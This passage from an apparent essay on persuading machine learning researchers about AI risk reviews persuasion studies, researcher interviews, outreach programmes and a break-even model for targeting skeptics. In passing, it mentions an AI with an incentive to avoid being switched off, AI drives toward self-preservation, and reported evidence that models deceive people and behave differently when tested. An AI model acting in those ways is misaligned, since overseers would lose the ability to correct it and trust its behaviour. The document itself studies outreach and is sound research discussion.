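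In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. In 2017 they showed 727 American adults one of three videos edited from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. In the first, Lynas presented only the benefits of the crops. In the second, he listed his old beliefs and said why he now considered them myths. The third added an account of how he had changed his mind, which began when he noticed that he trusted science on climate change but not on crops.

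Both conversion videos made his arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Neither made him seem significantly more credible, and the longer explanation had no measurable advantage over the short one. Lyons and colleagues estimated that this increase in perceived strength made attitudes to the crops more favourable by about 0.15 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Including the other paths in their statistical model reduces the overall difference to about 0.08 points for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one.

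There are several reasons to treat the explanation cautiously:

- More than half of the people who saw the first video also thought that Lynas had changed his mind, although he did not say so in it. This weakens the comparison of credibility.
- Participants reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments. People who already liked the crops may have rated the arguments more generously.
- The questions about argument strength overlapped with the outcome. One asked whether an argument had made the participant feel confident about the crops.
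- No video showed someone who had always supported the crops answering the same objections.

The missing fourth video matters most for outreach because it would show whether the speaker needs to be a convert. Lyons, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, credited the message's two-sided form. In that form the speaker presents the old beliefs and then refutes them, which anyone who knows the objections well could do.

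University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* reports that stories from people who had once resisted the vaccine improved attitudes among unvaccinated adults. The result is encouraging because the audience was reluctant, and it does not depend on winning over a celebrity.

### When participants change their minds

The best large collection of successful persuasion comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to challenge it. They mark any reply that changes their view with the Greek letter delta. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015. The study was observational, so the patterns it found may not be causal. It also concerns the people who posted the opinions, not the onlookers.

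Most posters kept their view, though they had asked for help changing it. In discussions that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. This pattern held among first-time forum users, so experienced debaters arriving early does not fully explain it.

Some back-and-forth was associated with success, but long exchanges almost never ended in a change of view. When a challenger had replied five times, the success rate was about one in 3,000, and none of the 129 challengers who replied six or more times succeeded. This is partly to be expected, since a poster who is convinced by the second reply has little reason to continue. Still, it suggests that a tenth reply to the same objection is usually wasted.

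People were more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, up to a point. The variety of arguments seems to explain this, because several people making the same argument did worse than one person alone. Successful replies also tended to use different words from the original post and to link to evidence. Replies with overly intense language were less likely to succeed. A hostile remark might therefore do little harm with onlookers but still make its target less likely to be persuaded.

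Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post whether its writer would change their mind. Their best method ranked a persuadable poster above an unpersuadable one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who tried a version of the task did no better than chance. Someone who thinks they can tell from a skeptic's essays whether he is open to persuasion is probably overconfident, although a decade of public statements contains more information than one forum post.

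LeCun never invited anyone to change his view, and he has far more to lose than an anonymous forum user. The low success rate on ChangeMyView is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often entrenched skeptics can be persuaded. It may be more accurate for doctoral students who ask a safety researcher to explain the case for worrying.

### An audience at a talk on AI risk

The closest recent measurement on AI comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

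About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They answered the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, with an added instruction to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

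| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the arguments changed their views more, as one would expect if many of them were hearing the case properly for the first time. Soares and Kestin call the apparent reversal among experts tentative, since it is based on two people. They suggest that experts may have found counterarguments more convincing, such as the idea that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

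Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting account than if people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down. That rules out chance fairly well, but it does not show why people changed their answers. Some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people completed only the first survey, and those who were unimpressed may have been more likely to leave or to skip the second survey. People also reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known very little.

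The event had no control group and no skeptic on stage, so it cannot show how watching experts disagree affects people. The audience was also unusual, because 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A useful experiment would randomly assign machine learning students to watch LeCun alone, Bengio alone, both together or an unrelated talk, and survey them again several months later.

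### What carries over to AI risk

Schmid and Betsch could count a shift towards vaccination as a success in their experiments because the scientific evidence supported vaccination. Nobody can judge an AI debate by which way the audience shifts, because AI researchers themselves are divided. LeCun disagrees with many of his colleagues about systems that do not exist yet, which is very different from denying that vaccines work.

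This makes it risky to reply by exposing the skeptic's technique. Mr Miller wanted a guarantee of perfect safety, and the advocate told the audience that this was a known trick. LeCun could say the same about Russell's demand for proofs of safety. Russell could answer that a failed vaccine does not endanger the whole species. Whether his demand is reasonable depends on how large the danger is, so calling it a trick assumes the answer. Replying to the content of LeCun's argument avoids this problem.

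The benefit of replying probably carries over, since a one-sided message can influence people whether or not it is true. A safety researcher who joins a programme where LeCun would otherwise speak alone should expect to weaken LeCun's effect on the audience, and LeCun should expect to weaken Hinton's if he joins him. Organising a new debate is harder to justify on this evidence, because it gives the opponent listeners he would not have had. A written answer like Alexander's letter to Pinker avoids that problem, and five of Schmid and Betsch's six experiments used written discussions. But their participants read the reply immediately after the claim, while many people who read an interview with LeCun will never see an answer published elsewhere.

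Whether a panel creates false balance depends on the question it debates. Surveyed researchers split about evenly on whether the risk is at least 10%, so two speakers on each side represent them fairly well. Koehler's economics results suggest that such a panel would do little to distort how divided they seem. Researchers agree more on other questions, such as whether AI safety research should have a higher priority. An evenly divided panel on that question would probably make the field look more split than it is.

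The film experiments point to a different problem, which can arise without a consensus. Yudkowsky and LeCun both hold views far from the median estimate of 10%, and an audience that hears only the two of them may conclude that hardly any researchers are in between. Two speakers with more typical views would give a better picture. Organisers could also read out survey results at the start, but Koehler's participants misjudged the experts even with exact figures. Putting three worried researchers on stage against one skeptic would suggest a consensus that the surveys do not show.

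The research on converts gives outreach workers a modest reason to care less about converting someone famous. If Lynas was persuasive because he explained what was wrong with his old beliefs, a lesser-known researcher could make the same case as Bengio by using his account of why he stopped expecting human-level AI to be decades away. But most of the people who watched Lynas knew little about genetically modified crops, whereas machine learning researchers know LeCun's record and might treat a reversal by him as evidence in a way that Lynas's audience did not. A prominent believer who turned skeptic could use the same kind of story, although Lyons and colleagues tested only a conversion towards the scientific consensus and warn that conversions in other directions may work differently.

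## What happens when ordinary researchers are approached directly

About half of the researchers who had a long private conversation about AI risk in 2022 reported months later that it had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result can't be compared directly with the eight weeks of argument that barely moved the superforecasters, because nobody asked the researchers how far their beliefs had moved or in which direction. The researchers were also volunteers, and very few people who get such an invitation accept it.

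### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations, according to the project's archive page, *Interviews*. Most of the interviewees were early in their careers. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, only three were full professors, and the median age was about 30.

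The conversations took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates paid participants, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Each interview began with questions about the researcher's work, what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world might look like in fifty years or more. Gates then described deep learning's progress since 2012 and asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, and if so when.

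The next question was about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Gates asked the researcher to imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to translate such wishes exactly into mathematics, so the system might pursue something slightly different. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked a similar question about instrumental convergence, using the example of an AI with an incentive to avoid being switched off.

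Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that AI this capable would arrive. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. Thirty researchers said at some point that it would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date. These conversations took place months before ChatGPT was released, so flat disbelief is probably rarer today.

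The alignment argument divided them. Of the 95 people who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Common objections were:

- Researchers will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- People are not perfectly aligned with each other either, and society copes.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
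- Nobody will give an AI an objective that leads to such behaviour.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

When interviewees objected to instrumental convergence, they mostly said that designers would choose a safe objective or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. LeCun gave nearly the same answers to Russell's coffee robot example in 2019. Some interviewees may have got these answers from him, but an engineer would also naturally give them, so LeCun may be expressing the common sense of his field as much as shaping it.

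### The follow-up

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on any of the others, the share affected would be 43% (42 of 97), so missing replies are not a serious problem here.

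Recruitment is a bigger problem. Gates invited NeurIPS and ICML authors at random, but recalled that usually fewer than 5% responded. Gates thought this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help or earn some money. At those rates, a thousand invitations would lead to fewer than 50 interviews and perhaps 25 reports of a lasting effect.

The email did not mention AI safety, which probably kept the sample from being mostly people who were already worried. The sample is therefore more informative than one made up of people who signed up to discuss extinction.

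The follow-up question allowed only a yes or a no. A researcher who came away thinking the case for worry was weaker than expected could truthfully have answered yes. The friendly interviewer who had paid the researchers also asked the question, and some of them may have wanted to be encouraging.

The study also had no control group. Some of these researchers might have thought more about AI risk that year without the interview, because they read something or talked to a colleague. Gates could have controlled for this by recruiting volunteers in the same way, randomly assigning half of them to a paid conversation about something else, and asking everyone the same questions about AI risk before and after. The low response rate would not have invalidated that comparison, although the result would still apply only to people who accept such invitations.

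It is unclear what most of the 12 new actions were. Gates asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who responded were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. None of them were among the 12 people who later reported a new action, so interest expressed in the interviews was evidently a poor guide to what people would do.

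### Who was receptive

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has published. Neither age nor working in industry rather than at a university made much difference. Gates examined dozens of such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the weaker ones are probably due to chance. One assistant labelled most of the transcripts, without a systematic second check.

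People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. But 30 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment before. The interviews may have affected newcomers more, as Soares's talk at Harvard seems to have done, but Gates found it hard to tell.

Near the end, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything. The 24 who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and nobody who said no later reported a new action at work. Hardly anything else predicted a lasting effect, including when researchers expected advanced AI to arrive and how they reacted to the arguments. The 41% who said yes is an inflated figure, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. But anyone doing outreach can ask the same question, and the answer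 seems informative.

The evidence on seniority is mixed. After the interviews, Gates believed that established researchers have more settled views of the world and need a longer, more individual dialogue than students do. The interview data do not show this difference, but the sample included only three full professors, probably too few to reveal one. Marius Hobbhahn, who discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics as a student in Tübingen, Germany, found that more senior people were quicker to dismiss the problem. He had spoken to only a handful of professors and stressed that this was weak evidence.

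Hobbhahn suggested that professors' standing depends on their current field, and that they have seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He also thought a professor might not take a student very seriously. Gates had an appointment, a budget and a Stanford affiliation, which may be part of why the highly cited researchers in those interviews listened. If so, who delivers the message matters more for senior researchers than for students.

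### How to explain the subject

Hobbhahn's conversations included talks, group meetings and chats in front of a poster, mostly with doctoral students. Most people were more open than he had expected. Many assumed at first that AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical software, and the idea that AI is just a tool was very common. People found deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance, much easier to believe in than a system that does harm nobody intended.

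He had more success when he began with a technical problem, such as the fact that nobody understands how a neural network reaches its answers. When he began with extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously, and some seemed to think he wanted attention. He also learned to send academics papers instead of blog posts, and to suggest safety topics close to their existing work.

Even researchers who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their work. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that moving into a small and slightly suspect field could end their careers. Many preferred to describe their existing project as safety research. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers worry, and let his listeners draw their own conclusions. He found himself more willing to take criticism, and the conversations felt less like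 failures to him. He knew of people who had gone into AI safety after talking to him, but he didn't say how many.

A small pilot study by Gates and Collin Burns gives some support for favouring technical material. They asked about 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compares how engineers and philosophers think about AI risk. A talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman came next. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, though both were popular among people already worried about AI.

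In their comments, the readers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for experimental evidence. The study did not measure whether the pieces changed their estimate of the danger. One commenter pointed out that some of the best-liked pieces were the least direct about extinction, so people might enjoy them and then work on something that does little to prevent it. The same people read all eight pieces in a set order, which could have influenced the ratings.

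Machine learning researchers respond to different arguments about AI risk. An academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members found that those on the left responded more to concerns about job losses and biased algorithms, and libertarians to concerns about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were surprisingly open to arguments about extinction, perhaps because they tend to think of civilisation as fragile.

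### What Field's survey adds

Field asked researchers what they knew as well as what they believed. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a fellowship programme in Cambridge. He took his list of objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.

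Respondents who saw future AI as a tool tended to want human-level AI sooner. The table shows how familiarity with three concepts correlated with agreement with four statements. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

| Familiarity with | "Catastrophic risks are generally overstated" | "We can always just turn off our AIs" | Advanced AI will develop drives to preserve itself | Technical researchers should be concerned |
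|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

These relationships are weak. Even in the strongest, −0.30, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether people think they can always turn an AI off. Familiarity with the alignment problem itself was almost unrelated to any of the four beliefs, and familiarity with any of the three concepts was at most weakly related to whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

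Field concluded that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises, and that communication should begin with the concepts. The abstract overstates the unfamiliarity by giving 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, when in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

As the first section noted, skeptics have little reason to learn the vocabulary, so the correlation could exist even if a lecture on instrumental convergence would change nobody's mind. Friendships could also explain it, since someone who spends time with safety researchers is likely to pick up both their vocabulary and their concerns.

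The makeup of the sample is another possible explanation. The ten or so safety researchers knew the concepts well, and they rated the claim that people can always turn AI off an average of 1.29 on a five-point scale, while academics rated it 2.93. A small group that differs so much from everyone else can produce much of a −0.30 correlation by itself. The correlation would be more informative with the safety researchers excluded.

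Field's survey also included a short experiment that bears on this more directly. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose a little afterwards, but Field could not show that the texts had made a difference. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence against long conversations, but it doesn't support the idea that explaining the concepts is enough.

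### What holds researchers back

People who do outreach have argued among themselves about whether the groups building human-level AI know the risks. On Twitter, Spencer Greenberg asked what people thought of Kerry Vaughan's accusation that these groups do know and recklessly continue. Michael Page doubted that they knew. He said that nobody had laid out the case very clearly, and that the burden of proof was rightly high for a claim that building something will kill everyone.

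Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was skeptical of this. He thought it was very hard to convince someone that their job does more harm than good, however strong the arguments, and cited the saying that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

Rob Bensinger disagreed with both of them. He wrote that there were already a great many introductions in every style, and that researchers could talk much more about AI risk without coming close to quitting their jobs. He thought the main problem was that those who changed their minds didn't tell their colleagues. In his view, they kept quiet because the subject sounded like science fiction, others might take it as an attack on the field, and scientists have few customs for deciding not to build something. He wanted everyone to be much blunter about what they believed.

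Gates's interviews support part of each view. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, which fits Bensinger's claim that many had never encountered the argument in any detail. But about 40 of the 95 who responded to the argument never accepted it, so hearing it was often not enough to persuade them. Those who did not want to work on alignment mostly said that they had other priorities or the wrong skills, or that they needed to see examples in current systems. Few people would name their salary as the reason for an opinion, so these answers do little to test Habryka's explanation. Most of the interviewees also worked at universities, while his explanation applies best to employees of the companies that build the most powerful models.

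By 2026 many of those employees had expressed concern without resigning. Hundreds at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the July letter on a possible slowdown, which their employers also endorsed, and most signers presumably kept building AI. Habryka's explanation therefore seems to account better for what researchers do about the risk than for whether they believe in it.

Bensinger's call for bluntness is hard to combine with Hobbhahn's advice not to bring up extinction until someone asks. A technical introduction may work better in any one conversation, but if everyone avoids mentioning extinction because it sounds odd, it will keep sounding odd. A researcher who learns later that the underlying concern was extinction may also feel misled. It would be fairly easy to compare the two openings by randomly assigning them to people who had agreed to talk, but nobody seems to have done so.

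### Hostile approaches and mass campaigns

Outreach can be blunt about the danger without being hostile to the people who build AI. Byrnes describes an activist who accuses a researcher of hastening the apocalypse and tells him to join a movement against knowledge and progress. The researcher tells the activist to get lost. The next time someone raises the subject, even with much better arguments, he dismisses it as something stupid he has already heard. Byrnes recommends treating researchers as future allies and starting from what they already think. He also accepts that some reasonable people have considered all the arguments and still put the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

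His warning is based on experience and common sense rather than measurements. It fits evidence from ChangeMyView, where replies with very intense language were less likely to change the poster's mind. It also means a failed conversation can do more harm than wasting an hour, particularly with senior researchers, because there are few of them.

One forum writer proposed doing this on a very large scale. The plan was to use individual conversations to recruit all the researchers who make AI more capable into safety work until someone solves the alignment problem, with each recruit mentoring further recruits. An experienced member of the forum advised strongly against it:

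- More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2019, and with engineers the total runs into the hundreds of thousands. Talking to them all would take hundreds of thousands of hours or more.
- Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and were not convinced.
- AI researchers enjoy their work and earn high salaries, and safety research did not have enough mentors or well-defined problems to absorb many newcomers.
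- An organised campaign to talk people round might strike them as strange or even unethical.
- Telling many people how powerful AI could become might encourage reckless ones to race for it.

The critic also argued that moving people out of ordinary AI research would hardly slow it down. The critic assumed that each doubling of effort in a field produces the same amount of progress. Suppose 300 people work on safety and 30,000 on making AI more capable, and a campaign moves 100 from the larger group to the smaller. Safety research grows by a third, or 0.42 of a doubling. Capabilities research shrinks by a third of one percent, or about 0.005 of a doubling. Almost all of the benefit comes from adding 100 safety researchers, and recruiting 100 equally able students would have added as many.

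A collaborator on the plan replied that fewer than 1,000 people, at a few companies and top universities, were responsible for most of the progress that matters. A thousand conversations of 45 minutes each would take 750 hours, which is manageable. The difficulty is getting people to agree to them, and employees of leading companies are probably no easier to reach than the authors who ignored Gates's paid invitation.

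### Arkose and the Alignment Workshops

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered machine learning professionals a call about catastrophic risks from AI and how to work on them. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it spoke to 311 people. Calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of participants had only one. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people a week, most of them strangers, and 2.3% responded, even though it had selected authors who seemed likely to benefit.

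About half of the participants filled in a form after the call, and 78% of those, roughly 126 people, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. They make up 40% of everyone who had a call. In an earlier funding application, Arkose reported that the most common estimate was an acceleration of one to three months. Three people reported a significant change in direction. Most respondents were therefore describing a faster move into a field they were already heading towards, rather than a conversion.

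Long-term results are much scarcer. At the time of that application, 12 people had answered a form six months after their call. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Arkose put the cost at around $1,000 per call for the following year. The calls evidently did not depend on one unusually persuasive person, since Arkose reported that Victoria Brook, who replaced Gates as director in 2024, got almost the same feedback from participants (76% reported an acceleration, against 79% for Gates).

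In 2025 Arkose ran short of money. It appealed for $200,000 to continue for another year and said several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their standard. It did not raise the money and announced that it was closing. In the announcement, Arkose said funders had given it little or no feedback, and guessed that some feared a call that went badly would put senior people off AI safety.

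FAR.AI, the safety organisation that Gates joined as head of community, now hosts the Alignment Workshops, which bring researchers together in person. According to FAR.AI's *Past Events*, 80 leading machine learning researchers attended the first one, in San Francisco in February 2023. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended the December 2025 meeting, where talks covered evidence that leading models already deceive people and behave differently when tested. More than 200 people attended the London workshop in March 2026, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, and FAR.AI scheduled another in Seoul for July.

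Growing attendance suggests that many researchers now consider the subject worth a trip, but it doesn't show that the workshops changed their minds, because attendees may have been concerned about AI risk before they arrived. One participant, who described the London event in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, was on an AI safety fellowship, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. FAR.AI could learn more by asking everyone it invites, including those who decline, the same few questions about AI risk and their current work before the event and a year later.

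## Comparing the returns of each approach

Nobody has reliable figures for how much outreach to a famous skeptic achieves compared with the same effort spent on less famous researchers. A simple model can still show how likely the skeptic must be to change their mind before they are the better choice. Its inputs are illustrative, so the results are worked examples and not estimates.

### The break-even chance

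Let *p* be the chance that outreach causes the skeptic to reverse his position. His changed stance has a direct worth *S*, which includes any money, headlines and testimony that come with it. He also has *n* followers, a share *c* of them follow him, and each changed researcher is worth *v*. The expected return on approaching him is

*p* × (*S* + *n* × *c* × *v*).

With the same effort, an outreach worker could reach *m* researchers directly. If a share *q* of them change lastingly, the return is *m* × *q* × *v*. The two approaches do equally well when

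*p* = *m* × *q* × *v* / (*S* + *n* × *c* × *v*).

Suppose the effort is enough for 100 conversations, and *q* is 15%, the share of Gates's interviewees who later reported a new action at work. Let *v* be 1, so that returns are counted in changed researchers. Suppose also that the skeptic's reversal is worth 50 changed researchers by itself, and that 2% of his 2,000 followers change their views after he does. The conversations then return 15 and a reversal returns 50 + 40 = 90, so the skeptic is the better choice if his chance of reversing is above 15/90, or about 17%.

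Gates interviewed only volunteers, so 15% may be far too high for other researchers. If *q* is actually a tenth of that, the conversations return only 1.5 and the break-even chance falls below 2%.

### Which inputs decide the answer

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even chance if the input is five times smaller | Break-even chance if it is five times larger |
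|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers reached, *m* | 100 | 3% | 83% |
| Share lastingly changed, *q* | 15% | 3% | 83% |
| Direct worth of the reversal, *S* | 50 | 30% | 5% |
| Share of followers who follow, *c* | 2% | 26% | 6% |

Changing *n* has the same effect as changing *c*. The break-even chance is most sensitive to *m* and *q*, but an organiser can at least count conversations. Arkose estimates that each call costs $1,000, so 100 calls would cost $100,000. At its response rate, arranging them would take more than 4,000 invitations.

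Measuring *q* is harder, partly because people can change in different ways. About half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and using 51% for *q* would raise the break-even chance to 57%. But a change of belief without action may be worth much less. If it is worth a tenth as much, the conversations return 5.1 and the break-even chance is about 6%, lower than in the original example.

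*S* is the least certain input because it could be close to zero or very large. A skeptic might announce that he had been wrong and go back to his old research. Or he might do what Bengio did and attract 300 million Canadian dollars for a safety organisation. At $1,000 a call and a *q* of 15%, changing one researcher costs about $6,700, so the same sum would pay to change tens of thousands of researchers, if that many existed and took the call. With an *S* of 10,000, the break-even chance is about 0.15%. Few skeptics could raise that much, but the small chance of a very large *S* is the best argument for trying to persuade them.

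Nobody has measured *c* for existential risk, and the surveys after 2023 do not indicate that it is large across the whole field. LeCun's record puts only a loose limit on *p*, because the public record does not show how many serious attempts people have made to persuade him. He has kept his public position for about seven years since the *Scientific American* article. If he had faced one serious attempt a year, each with a one-in-six chance of success, he would have had a 28% chance of not changing his mind. With three attempts a year, the chance would be about 2%. Both *p* and *q* should exclude people who would have changed their minds anyway, for example because of a new language model.

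Research on seeding, the choice of whom to tell first so that information spreads, gives some support to approaching ordinary researchers. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) reports a mathematical result by Akbarpour and colleagues that, in a large enough network, telling slightly more people at random spreads information further than telling a smaller, perfectly chosen group. The result holds on average over random networks, and only if the information reaches a sizeable share of the network. If concern about AI stops spreading after a step or two, a star researcher's own contacts matter more.

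An outreach worker can also look for well-connected people who are not famous. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because popular people appear on many people's lists of friends. Asking a random researcher to name a colleague therefore tends to lead to someone better connected. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review of this effect, describes a field trial in which this kind of targeting was more efficient than random choice for 34 of 117 outcomes. That result is modest, but asking for a name takes very little effort.

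### Adding onlookers

A public exchange adds a third term, *A* × *d* × *w*, where *A* is the size of the audience, *d* is the share who become more concerned minus the share who become less concerned, and *w* is the value of changing one onlooker's mind. If the second share is larger, *d* is negative.

Suppose 100,000 people watch a debate with the skeptic, and one changed onlooker is worth a hundredth of a changed researcher. A net shift of three percentage points, the size of the doubtful Munk swing, is worth 30 changed researchers. That is twice the return on the 100 conversations, even if the skeptic never changes his mind. If the three points go to the skeptic, as they did in the published Munk figures, the debate loses 30 and needs a 50% chance of converting him to match the conversations. Nobody should expect that from a stage debate, so the likely effect on the audience should decide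 whether to hold one.

Reaching onlookers in writing is cheap. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about the risks, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. Twenty of the readers were friends and relatives. The other 80 cost $125.71 in total, or about $1.57 each, so one Arkose call costs as much as more than 600 readers. But Wilson had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how the text had affected them. If one reader in a hundred stayed more concerned, each lasting change would have cost about $157, against $6,700 for each researcher the calls changed. The calls would then be better value only if changing one researcher was worth more than changing about 40 readers.

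One of Wilson's four texts relied on expert opinion. It did neither best nor worst, and the differences between the texts could be due to chance. The sample was too small to show whether famous names impress the public, which is part of what *S* is supposed to measure.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay on the news site Transformer, argues for outreach to the general public. It argues that customers, workers and voters have more leverage over AI companies than researchers do, and that people in the safety field have mostly talked to each other. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants advocates to start from things people already worry about, such as their children or a data centre near their home.

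The essay also reports the opposing view of the commentator Anton Leicht, who fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints would end up dropping existential risk. He thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. In the model's terms, he is warning that *w* can be negative too, because some newly worried onlookers may make good policy less likely.

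In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly written about existential risk online. Transformer treats the attack as a reason to give frightened people a political outlet. The attack is also a reason for advocates to consider the few people who might react worst to a warning, as well as the average listener.

Large audiences may also hear a different message from the one the speaker intended. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, one participant thought people took the slogan "Pause AI" more generally to mean that AI is dangerous and that they can support a feasible response. The other worried that people would hear a demand to stop all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. If that worry is right, some of the onlookers counted in *d* support a policy the speaker does not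 want.

### Adding time

Returns that arrive after the important decisions are worth little. Suppose companies and governments have a 20% chance each year of making those decisions permanently. A change that takes effect after *t* years then keeps 0.8^*t* of its value, which is 80% after one year and 33% after five.

If the conversations take effect after one year and a skeptic's reversal after five, the break-even chance rises from 17% to 41%. If the delays are swapped, it falls from 17% to 7%. This is possible because doctoral students may need five years to gain any influence, while a famous convert could testify to a legislature within a year. A short deadline favours people who can act soon, and they may be neither skeptics nor students.

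Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since come to favour a slower pace, so events may soon test her guess. She also thought that many people already accept the risk but have not acted on it, and that helping them organise is not hard. The value of *q* for persuasion is irrelevant for these people.

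Grace argued that even a short delay would be valuable, because a year contains eight billion person-years and only a tiny part of that has to go into useful work. Public opinion and international politics can also change in a year. So if outreach to one group slows development, it makes slower approaches, such as persuading students, more valuable.

### If the skeptic is right

In the model so far, every newly worried researcher is a gain. If LeCun is right about the danger, each one is a loss, because she gives up more useful work and passes an error on to others. Both *v* and *S* are then negative, and the best approach is the one that converts the fewest people. The break-even formula doesn't show this reversal, because the minus signs cancel and the result is still 17%.

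An advocate who speaks only to receptive people is unlikely to discover a flaw in her argument. Suppose she gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound. A sympathetic student would accept it 60% of the time if it is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't, so his agreement should raise her confidence only to 55%. A strong critic would find a fatal flaw 80% of the time if there is one, and would wrongly claim to find one 30% of the time if there isn't. Her confidence should rise to 78% if he finds no flaw and fall to 27% if he says he has found one.

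This information is valuable whether or not the critic changes his mind. Suppose an exchange has a 5% chance of exposing a serious error, and correcting the error is worth 200 changed researchers because many people could redirect their work. The exchange then has an expected value of 10 changed researchers, not counting the chance that the critic changes his mind. Including this value lowers the chance of persuading him needed to break even from 17% to about 6%.

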